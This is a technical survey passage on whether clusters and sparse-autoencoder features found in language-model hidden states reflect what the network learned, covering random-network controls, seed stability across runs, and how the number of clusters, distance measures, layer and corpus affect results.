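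The partly random SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automatic test of readability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test where a classifier detected a concept from a single feature. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

But the soft-frozen directions are much less random than the name suggests. A cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°. If it starts at right angles to a useful direction, it can turn until its cosine with that direction is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version, which accounts for the close match in editing, can therefore learn a good deal.

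Freezing parts completely is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. In the JumpReLU design with 160 active features, freezing the decoder or the encoder lowered the variance explained from 0.85 to about 0.6, while the soft-frozen version reached 0.79. Editing scores for the BatchTopK design fell from 0.72–0.74 to around 0.6. But a BatchTopK SAE with completely random directions and 225 active features still matched the trained version at detecting concepts from single features, with an accuracy of 0.70 (guessing gives 0.50). Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

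### Structure that comes from the text

Even when an algorithm finds real structure in the hidden states, the network may not have learned it, because similar texts can produce similar hidden states in any network. Running the algorithm on evenly spread data can reveal borders that it invents, but checking whether structure comes from the text requires running the same text through an untrained network.

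*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes such a test on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares SAEs for the trained models with SAEs for several random versions. Some random versions had new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had the weights from before training. The control was a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

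In the largest model, automatic readability scores for the random versions, in which words had fixed identities, overlapped with those for the trained model. Scores for the control, which had trained weights but gave words no fixed identity, were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The residual stream helps explain this. All occurrences of "in" share an embedding, which stays in the stream even when the layers are random. The general group for "in" could therefore appear in an untrained Qwen. The medical subgroup might too, because random attention still mixes in some of the surrounding medical vocabulary. Tony Plate raised the same objection to Elman's word classes.

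A little algebra shows how a random layer can preserve structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few items are active in the output, with the same strengths but in new directions, so an SAE that could find them in the input may well find them in the output. The study also passed word vectors through small random networks and found that SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs at the same accuracy. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, but the study does not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

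One measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models remained tied to one or a few. A cluster of different words with a shared meaning is thus better evidence of learning than one made up of a single word. The study's claim is only that average readability scores can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more in the trained ones.

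### Same prompts, different weights

Rumbelow's comparison addresses both charges. She took 1,176 harmful requests from five collections and 1,176 harmless ones from another, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. She then ran exemplar partitioning (EP), without labels, on every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. She used both the base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Afterwards she counted how many harmful prompts fell in regions that contained no harmless ones.

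| Input to the clustering | Harmful prompts in unmixed clusters |
|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 27% |
| Base Gemma, across layers | 2–23% |
| Base Llama, layers 10–14 | 23–53% |
| Tuned Gemma, best layer | 99% |
| Tuned Llama, best layer | 100% |

EP would return regions from any of these models, but only the tuned models' regions separate the two kinds of prompt almost completely. The prompts and the algorithm were the same for the base and tuned versions, so neither can explain the difference.

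The wholly harmful regions average 31.5 prompts in Gemma and 12.9 in Llama, so the result does not come from tiny regions, which would be unmixed automatically if they held one prompt each. If the labels were random, a region of 13 prompts would be entirely harmful about once in 8,000 cases. When Rumbelow shuffled the labels, the figures for the base models fell to almost nothing.

Part of the gap comes from the number of regions, since smaller regions tend to be less mixed. Comparing layers with similar numbers of regions makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it. With about 50 regions, the share was 23% in base Gemma and 54% in the tuned version. With about 60, it was 38% in base Llama and 87% in the tuned version.

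The word-count comparison is less conclusive. It used k-means with 161 clusters instead of EP, and it ignored sentence structure and length. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so the tuned models could be separating them partly by style. Rumbelow also put every prompt in a chat format that is familiar to the tuned models but probably not to the base ones. The last token may therefore carry less information about the prompt in a base model, whether or not that model distinguishes harmful requests.

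The result is good evidence that tuning makes distance in these models track something closely related to harmfulness, but it doesn't show that the regions have natural borders. Suppose the prompts lay evenly along a line, with all the harmful ones on the left half and the harmless ones on the right. If an algorithm cut the line into 161 equal pieces, only the middle piece would be mixed, and 99.4% of the harmful prompts would fall in unmixed pieces, even though the line has no gaps.

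## Do the same clusters come back with a different seed?

Rumbelow's regions changed when the network's weights changed, as they should if they reflect something the network learned. They should change much less when only the seed changes, because the seed sets the random choices in a run of the method, which have nothing to do with the network. A cluster that appears with one seed but not with others is therefore hard to attribute to the network.

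The random seed sets the starting centroids in k-means and Gaussian mixtures, and the starting weights in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In exemplar partitioning (EP), it sets the order of the data, which affects the regions.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 7 in one run may correspond to cluster 412 in another. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this problem by counting the pairs of hidden states that both runs put in the same cluster and correcting the count for chance.

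For example, k-means with K = 3 has two equally good solutions for the four colour-and-language points: one splits only the red words by language, the other only the blue words. Suppose that there are two hidden states at each point, eight in all, and that two runs find different solutions. The eight states form 28 pairs. Each run puts 8 of these pairs together, six within the colour it leaves whole and one in each of its smaller clusters. Only 4 pairs, those at the same point, are together in both runs. If we shuffled the members at random but kept the cluster sizes, we would expect 8 × 8 / 28 = 2.29 such pairs. The index divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess:

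ARI = (4 − 2.29) / (8 − 2.29) = 0.30

Identical clusterings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. Without the correction for chance, the two runs would score 71% (20 of the 28 pairs), mainly because both keep most pairs apart. With K = 2, a run that splits by colour and a run that splits by language score −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

Centroids and SAE features are vectors, so researchers can also compare them directly by cosine, once they have decided which vector in one run corresponds to which in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Other studies use other rules, and the choice can matter. Suppose a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7. Direction a₁ in one run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with b₁ and b₂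 in another run, and a₂ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.3 with them. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, so only a₂ has a match. If each direction is instead paired with whichever vector in the other run is closest, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁.

- If each direction takes its nearest partner, a₁ and a₂ both choose b₁, and both count as matched.
- The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.3. Only a₂ counts as matched.
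- If two directions have to be each other's nearest partner, only a₁ and b₁ match.

The usual threshold for matching SAE features across seeds is a cosine of 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46° between two matched directions, at which only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though an SAE could use one for red and the other for blue.

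A shared offset inflates cosines between centroids just as it does between hidden states. With the four points shifted by 10 along the colour axis, a K = 2 run that splits by colour has centroids at (13, 0) and (7, 0), and one that splits by language has centroids at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Every centroid from one run has a cosine of 0.995 with both centroids from the other, even though the two clusterings are unrelated. Subtracting the mean makes these cosines zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) makes this correction in a study of archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to points derived from the data. It argues that their reported stability across seeds comes from how they are initialised and how researchers measured it.

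### Clusters of hidden states

Rumbelow ran the most detailed seed test of a clustering method on language model activations. She clustered hidden states from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with EP at three resolutions, with five data orders at each. For each pair of runs, she matched regions with the Hungarian algorithm by comparing the means of their members. She then averaged each region's cosine similarity to its matches. Finally, she ranked the regions by a score that can be computed from a single run and divided them into fifths.

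| Average regions per run | Matched cosine, lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 303 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The score is log₁₀(n × c²), where n is the number of members in the region and c is the region's coherence. Coherence is the length of the average of the members' unit vectors, so it is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out.

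We can see why this combination should work by supposing that two runs each draw n random members from the same region. The dot product of the two averages is then about c², and the squared length of each is about c² + (1 − c²)/n. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cosine:

cosine ≈ nc² / (nc² + 1 − c²)

With 5 members and a coherence of 0.5, sampling noise alone would give a cosine of only 0.63. With 400 members it would give 0.99, well above the 0.80–0.83 measured for the highest fifth. Something other than sampling noise must also lower the cosines, and Rumbelow points to the regions' borders. A different data order produces different exemplars, which move the borders, so two matched regions cover slightly different parts of the space.

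The score's rank correlation with matched cosine was about 0.68 at each resolution. The number of members alone correlated at 0.62–0.65 and coherence alone at 0.30–0.43, so most of the score's correlation comes from size. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring regions will therefore tend to keep common contexts. The general group for "in" would probably pass that filter more easily than the medical group, whether or not the model has a category for medical uses.

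These averages slightly overstate how well the runs match, because runs produce different numbers of regions and Rumbelow leaves out regions without a partner. They also lack a chance baseline. When there are thousands of candidates, a region may have a fairly similar partner even if the other run divided that part of the space quite differently.

There is less evidence for mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs). Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting centroids and measured how far apart the centroids were after training.

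| Starting centroids | Training steps | Distance between final centroids, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen hidden states | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 |
| K-means centroids | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 |

The k-means start gave the best fit to the data. The random-number start left the centroids almost equally far from one another, as independent random points in a high-dimensional space would be. This suggests that the centroids had not adjusted to where the data is dense or sparse. The three starts led to different solutions, but Shafran and colleagues did not repeat any of them with new seeds or match components between runs, so we can't tell whether a particular component, such as the one for "National", would return. Their main MFAs start from k-means, so any seed dependence in k-means can carry over to them.

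No published study seems to have run k-means or a Gaussian mixture with several seeds on the hidden states of individual tokens and reported how well the clusters agree. This is a large gap because researchers often interpret such clusters. The closest evidence comes from related data.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) encodes a language model's states with a second network, then uses k-means to sort tokens into twelve groups. Refitting the clustering with the same settings but a different seed reproduced the groups with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.61. The study treats this figure as a ceiling and shows that changing the number of clusters does not lower agreement further. That is a fair way to test the settings, but an ARI of 0.61 between seeds means that many pairs of tokens are grouped together in one run and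 separated in the next.

Clusters seem to come back more consistently when K, the number of clusters, is small. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors for words before any context. Agreement between runs fell as K rose but stayed far above chance. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) clustered features of 1,625 reasoning traces from Qwen3 with K = 4 and 50 random starts, then assigned 251 traces from another model to the clusters. In 42 of the 50 runs, the cluster that received most of these traces matched the same cluster from the original analysis. This test covers one conclusion drawn from the clusters and doesn't show how many traces switched clusters between runs.

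Gaussian mixtures show the same trend in neuroscience data. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) fitted mixtures with 5 to 60 components to descriptions of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. With more components, the results became extremely sensitive to the starting values.

*IDEEA* (2026), a method for steering language models, runs k-means ten times and keeps the best result, which is the standard remedy for bad starts. Ten runs are plenty for an easy problem like the four points with K = 2, where all ten random starts would end in the poor split only once in 59,049 attempts. But the procedure returns a single clustering, so finding out whether another ten starts would give the same one requires repeating the whole procedure.

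A paper can report a seed test without rerunning the clustering. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) divides hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B into 128 clusters and tests its results with five seeds. It states that it keeps the clusters fixed and reruns only the later stages of the analysis. The results hold across the five seeds, but this doesn't show that the clusters would come back with a different seed.

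### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested SAEs much more thoroughly. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

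By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. The share was only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The cosines fell into two groups, high for features with close partners and low for poorly matched "orphans". Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly reduced the number of orphans. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

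Agreement fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was also lower for the larger dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), where 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512 but only 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768, which also had twice as many active features. The larger dictionary still had far more matched features, 17,856 against 470. The percentage can therefore fall even as larger SAEs find more reproducible features, because they add unreproducible ones faster.

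Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. For each feature in one SAE, they searched the other 95 for a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

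Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and contributed less to the SAE's reconstruction. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. More training reduced the share of unstable features only up to a point, and around 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

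The directions of the unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and they occupied roughly the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE finds the same subspace but picks different directions within it. They tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

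K-means can divide an evenly filled circle just as arbitrarily. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation may not cover every unstable feature. By their measure, the subspace in GPT-2 also covers roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions. The finding is therefore much less specific than recovering a single plane would be.

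Their most useful control was an untrained GPT-2. SAEs trained on its hidden states had few stable features across a wide range of thresholds, but automatic readability scores for those features could still be high. So stability distinguished a trained network from a random one where readability might not have.

### Training data and crowded features

Two studies from late 2026 look at what makes a feature reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for counting features as shared.

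| SAE design, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, the SAE rebuilt hidden states nearly as well as the reference but shared only a sixth of its features. The low figures are partly due to the threshold for counting features as shared. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features, but the average cosine between decoder directions was only 0.45.

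Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of training data, and their results may provide little evidence about seeds. In two of their three examples of matched features, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. If so, SAEs trained with different seeds might agree even less.

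Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Features that match between two of those SAEs may match partly because of shared starting weights.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, without training a second SAE, which features would return. They used Pythia-70M, dictionaries of 8,192 features and three seeds, and counted a feature as stable if it had a partner in both of the other runs. The stable share of the dictionary was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. But nearly four fifths of the features in the SAEs with 256 were hardly ever active, and about 16% of the rest were stable.

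The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Ranking the pair by how often each feature was active gave the right order only 61% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected stable features to be less crowded, because they reasoned that every SAE would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded area in many ways.

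Features from two runs could match just because one run's features are densely packed. In a plane, for example, four directions at right angles are enough to put any other direction within 45° of one of them, which is a cosine of at least 0.707. A run could therefore pass the 0.7 threshold without finding the same features again. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features were active. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while a feature and its second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less, so most of the matches seem to be genuine.

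### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Published match rates for SAEs trained with different seeds range from 1% to 93%. The highest comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which trained a dictionary of only 15 features on whole sentences, so 93% means that about 14 of the 15 features returned. The lowest comes from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which counts only mutual nearest neighbours as matches.

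| Model | Features | What counts as a match, at a cosine of 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one partner | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest partner, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Nearest partner in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same one-to-one partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |
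| Gemma 3 and Llama models | 8 times the hidden state's dimensions | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1–4% |

The table doesn't show that GPT-2 has more reproducible features than Pythia-70M, because the 64% for Pythia-70M counts only features that reappeared in two other runs. A feature with a 75% chance of reappearing in any one run has only a 56% chance of reappearing in two independent runs. The matching rule alone doesn't explain the 1–4% either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one matching selected nearly the same features as nearest-partner matching, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Other choices, such as the length of training, probably account for much of the gap.

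EP's matched cosines of 0.59 to 0.83 can't be compared directly with the SAE figures. They are averages with no threshold, and they compare the means of regions, whereas the SAE figures compare learned directions. Another difference is that Rumbelow changed the data order between seeds, while the studies of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3 kept it fixed and changed only the starting weights. Changing both would be a harder test for an SAE.

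Most of these studies use few seeds, which adds uncertainty. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained tiny SAEs on a model of children's stories and compared features by when they were active. In one of its estimates, which used five seeds, differences between seeds contributed about twice as much error as the choice of test documents.

### Probes trained again on the same labels

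A linear probe is much less likely to change when retrained with a different seed, because the loss of a logistic regression has no poor local solutions. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has exactly one best solution, so training reaches the same probe from every starting point if it runs long enough. DiffMean has no random start, so only the choice of training examples can change its result.

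*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using three seeds that also changed how the data was split into training and test sets. In 10 of 11 models, the standard deviation of the probes' scores was below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers applied the probes to a different dataset, the scores for two of the models varied far more, by about 0.20.

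Similar scores don't guarantee similar directions. If colour and language always coincide in the data, a probe that detects colour can score as well as one that detects language.

### A unique best solution

Many researchers choose the number of clusters, K, by running the clustering repeatedly for each candidate value and picking the one with the most stable results. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes this method as popular. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), a study of clusters in short texts, gives the usual reason, which is that stable clusters are more likely to represent genuine patterns than random noise.

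Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in 2006 that this reasoning fails for large samples. With enough data, an ideal algorithm that always finds the best solution for its data gives the same clusters on new samples from the same source whenever there is a single best solution. *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019), which builds on this theory, also cites the result that clustering is unstable if a symmetry in the data makes several solutions equally good.

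If one solution is better than every clearly different one by some margin, a large enough sample will estimate their objective values accurately enough to preserve the order. When two solutions tie for best, random variation in each sample determines which one scores better, however large the sample is.

Clusters can come back with a different seed whether or not K is right. The K = 3 solutions for the four colour-and-language points are unstable because they have equal error. But if French and English differ slightly more among red words, with language coordinates of +1.1 and −1.1, while the blue words keep +1 and −1, splitting the red words reduces the error more than splitting the blue ones. With enough data, k-means will then always split red by language and leave blue whole. K = 2 and K = 4 also have unique best solutions, so all three values of K are stable, and stability does not distinguish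 the misleading K = 3 result from the others. K-means is just as stable on the evenly filled line, which has no groups to find.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a related theorem for SAEs. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. But the theorem assumes that every best solution contains the same features and that training finds one of these solutions. The seed tests cast doubt on these assumptions.

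Real algorithms often stop at a solution that isn't the best, a problem the 2006 theory leaves out. Suppose the data form ten tight, equally large groups, far apart, and k-means with K = 10 starts from ten randomly chosen points. The chance that each group receives exactly one starting point is 10!/10¹⁰, or 0.036%. If one group receives two and another none, the algorithm usually can't correct this, because no centroid crosses the empty space between them. Different seeds would then give different clusters even though the groups are real and K is correct. Spreading out the starting centroids makes this much less likely, but it can't guarantee the best solution for thousands of clusters.

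### What agreement and disagreement prove

If a cluster returns with every seed, it did not come from chance in the starting values, but it may still come from the text, the distance measure or the overall shape of the data. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses consistency across seeds as its main test on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, because nobody knows those models' true features. But a method that always started from the same fixed points would pass this test perfectly, whatever it found.

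Some evidence suggests that more stable features are more meaningful. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied SAEs for a model that predicts protein structures, for which biologists have already annotated many concepts. Across the best feature for each concept at each layer, stability had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how well the feature matched the annotation. Part of this correlation came from easy concepts, such as the identity of an amino acid, whose features were both stable and well matched. A simpler measure that needs only one SAE predicted readability at least as well as stability did.

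If runs with different seeds disagree, a researcher should not attribute the exact borders or directions from any one run to the network. The network may still have structure there. The runs may have divided a continuous shape at different places, chosen different directions in the same subspace, or missed real groups because of poor starting points. Comparing subspaces can reveal structure that the runs share even when their individual features differ, and comparing the runs' errors can show whether the solutions are equally good or some are worse.

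The medical "in" cluster from Qwen is a hard test of whether clusters return with a different seed. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* first forms 64 groups and then splits them in five more rounds, so a different division at any stage changes every cluster below it. If each token had a 95% chance of landing in the corresponding group at each of the six stages, independently of the others, only 74% of tokens would reach the corresponding final cluster. The general "in" cluster could appear with every seed even if the medical one appeared with only some.

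## How far do the clusters depend on the settings?

The random seed is arbitrary, but researchers deliberately choose the number of clusters, the distance measure, the layer to record and the text to use. If a cluster appears only under one combination of these choices, it may reflect the choices more than the network.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The Qwen run ended with 2,048 clusters because it started with 64 and doubled them five times. To choose the number from the data instead, researchers often use the elbow method. They try a range of values for K, the number of clusters, plot the total squared distance from the points to their centroids, and look for a bend after which extra clusters reduce the total much less. They can't just pick the K with the lowest total, because the best possible total keeps falling until every point has its own cluster.

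A curve can seem to bend even when the data have no groups. On the evenly filled line, the unexplained share of the variance is 1/K², so it falls from 100% to 25%, 11%, 6% and 4% as K rises from 1 to 5. Many people would see an elbow at 2 or 3.

The silhouette compares a point's own cluster with the next nearest one. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, then

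s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The researcher picks the K with the highest average silhouette score. In the four-point example, (3, 1) is 2 away from the other red point and on average 6.16 away from the blue ones, so it scores 0.68 when K = 2 splits the points by colour. It scores −0.31 when the split is by language. Because wide gaps between clusters raise the score, this method can select a few big clusters over the many small ones inside them.

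For Gaussian mixtures, *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) recommends the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores the likelihood directly:

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

L is the likelihood of the fitted mixture, p the number of free parameters and N the number of data points. The mixture with the lowest value is chosen, so an extra component must improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its parameters.

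With as much data as interpretability researchers use, BIC's penalty for extra parameters is tiny per hidden state. One more component in a rank-10 mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) for Gemma-2-2B adds about 25,000 parameters. With 100 million hidden states, adding it improves BIC if it raises the average log-likelihood per state by more than about 0.0023. If the states lie on a curved surface, which no small set of bell curves fits exactly, BIC will tend to select more components as the sample grows. BIC also assumes that tokens are independent, although tokens from the same document are related.

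BIC can still show that a chosen number of clusters is too low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* applied BIC to the original data used to claim that models' metaphors for time form two clusters, and BIC selected more than two. A direct count of the metaphorical images in newly collected answers gave an effective number of 6.23, meaning the answers were about as varied as if they used six equally common images.

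Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, tried the elbow and silhouette methods on hidden states from BERT and six other transformers. They used agglomerative (bottom-up hierarchical) clustering, which at each step merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the variance within clusters. The elbow curve never levelled off. The silhouette was best at K = 10, which would divide their 250,000 vectors into clusters of about 25,000 word occurrences on average.

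They then tried from 200 to 1,600 clusters and settled on 1,000 as a compromise. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) had also used 1,000, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. These limits are sensible for someone who has to read the clusters, but they don't come from any gap in the data.

Sajjad and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with 600 clusters and found largely the same trends across layers, such as word endings mattering more in early layers and parts of speech in later ones. This supports their conclusions about layers, but it doesn't show that any particular cluster exists at both settings, because the clusters could change while the averages stayed the same. Some averages do depend on the number of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues warn that very small clusters match labels too easily. For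 example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective".

*AlgoTrace* (2025) describes a similar check on two related models, Phi-4 and Phi-4R, as they worked on the travelling salesman problem. It compares responses by how often each k-means cluster occurs in them. The pattern of differences between responses was much the same with 30, 50 and 100 clusters, and the correlation between the results for 50 and 100 was above 0.98. The study used 50 as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. But any fine enough partition will tend to give similar responses similar cluster frequencies, even if the space has no natural groups.

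### What more clusters contain

Changing the number of clusters, K, can also change what kind of clusters appear. As K rose from 1,000 to 32,000, Gemma's MFA regions narrowed from themes towards word patterns, while most of Llama's stayed broad. Shafran and colleagues based this on labels from gpt-5-mini, which read 25 typical contexts for each sampled component. On a test sample of 29 components, its labels agreed perfectly with those of three people. Differences in normalisation and attention might explain why the two models differ, though Shafran and colleagues did not test that. Whatever the cause, the same K can produce different levels of detail in different models.

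The directions inside the components changed too. With more components, these directions more often separated meanings and less often separated forms such as upper and lower case. The medical use of "in" could therefore be a direction inside a general "in" region with fewer components and a region of its own with more. Whether a researcher reports the medical "in" as a separate category would depend on K.

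The distance threshold in exemplar partitioning (EP) has as much influence as K. In Rumbelow's runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lowering the threshold from the 10th percentile of distances to the 8th, 4th, 2nd and 1st raised the number of regions from 203 to 325, 1,193, 5,129 and 20,295.

These counts are also some evidence about whether there are gaps between groups of hidden states. If hidden states formed tight groups of similar size, far apart, the number of regions would plateau, staying the same over a range of thresholds. In the four-point example, every threshold between 0.2 and 1.8 gives two regions. Rumbelow's counts show no plateau, since each halving of the percentile multiplies the number of regions by about four. But with only five thresholds, Rumbelow could have missed a short plateau, and groups of very different sizes might not produce one at all. The counts also depend on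 the stopping rule, and Rumbelow did not measure how many more regions would have been found by waiting longer before stopping.

### Distance and preprocessing

All these methods depend on which hidden states count as close. For example, the point (3, 1) is closer to (3, −1) than to (6, 2) by Euclidean distance (2 versus 3.16), but closer to (6, 2) by cosine distance (0 versus 0.2), because (3, 1) and (6, 2) lie in the same direction. Clustering by cosine distance therefore assumes that the length of a hidden state doesn't matter.

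Scaling every vector to length one makes Euclidean and cosine distance rank all pairs in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance becomes twice the cosine distance. The important choice is then whether to normalise, and around which centre. Rumbelow subtracts a centre and normalises because she expects features to be directions. She says other measures would produce different dictionaries, but leaves the comparison for future work. Sajjad and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance on the original vectors.

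A few coordinates with huge values can dominate either measure. Timkey and van Schijndel, whose work Rumbelow cites, call them "rogue dimensions". Suppose each of the four colour-and-language points gets a third coordinate that is +10 or −10 at random. K-means with K = 2 will split the data by that coordinate and explain 91% of the variance, ignoring colour and language. Subtracting the mean, which removes a shared offset, doesn't help because the mean of the new coordinate is already zero.

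Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops any one of them from dominating, but it also changes the result for the original four points. They become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which gives colour and language equal weight. With K = 2, a split by language is now as good as a split by colour. The result also depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary as far as a transformer's architecture is concerned.

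### Cluster shape, layer and corpus

In a Gaussian mixture, the shape that each component may take affects how many components seem necessary to fit the data, because it may take several less flexible components to cover one long, tilted cloud. More flexible components require more parameters. According to *From Data to Program* (2026), a mixture of ten components in 50 dimensions has 1,010 parameters with diagonal covariances and 13,260 with full ones.

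For an MFA, the researcher also sets the rank, which is the number of directions in each component. *Latent characterisation of the complete BATSE gamma ray bursts catalogue* (2026), an astronomy study, chooses the rank and the number of components together by taking the pair with the lowest BIC. Shafran and colleagues fixed the rank at 10 in their large models to keep training manageable. On much smaller, task-specific datasets, they tried 25 to 250 components with ranks of 10 to 50 and reported the best combination.

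Besides its bias about shape, k-means tends to make clusters of similar size, as *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) shows. This suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. In speech from three languages, agglomerative and graph-based clustering recovered word types better than k-means did. The same bias would push k-means to split a common word like "in" into several clusters, whether or not the network divides it.

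The choice of text can rule out a cluster. Sajjad and colleagues kept at most ten occurrences of each word, because clustering 200,000 vectors took around 400 gigabytes of memory. A cluster containing only "in" could therefore have had at most ten members, and a medical subdivision of it would have been almost impossible to find. When they drew a second sample with rarer words, most of their trends held, but the results for two of the word lists changed slightly. They attribute this to the larger number of proper nouns.

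Rumbelow measured how the layer and corpus affect the number of regions in Gemma-2-2B. For each layer, she set the threshold using general text, then applied it to three kinds of material.

| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 | 73 | 89 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Code | 44 | 42 | 42 |

Chat gave the most regions at every layer, and its lead over code grew with depth. The counts depend on the threshold, and each run stopped at a different point, after about 14,000 hidden states for code at layer 4 and 80,000 for chat at layer 20. Counts of 89 regions for chat and 42 for code therefore don't show that the model has that many concepts for each.

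### Dictionary size and sparsity

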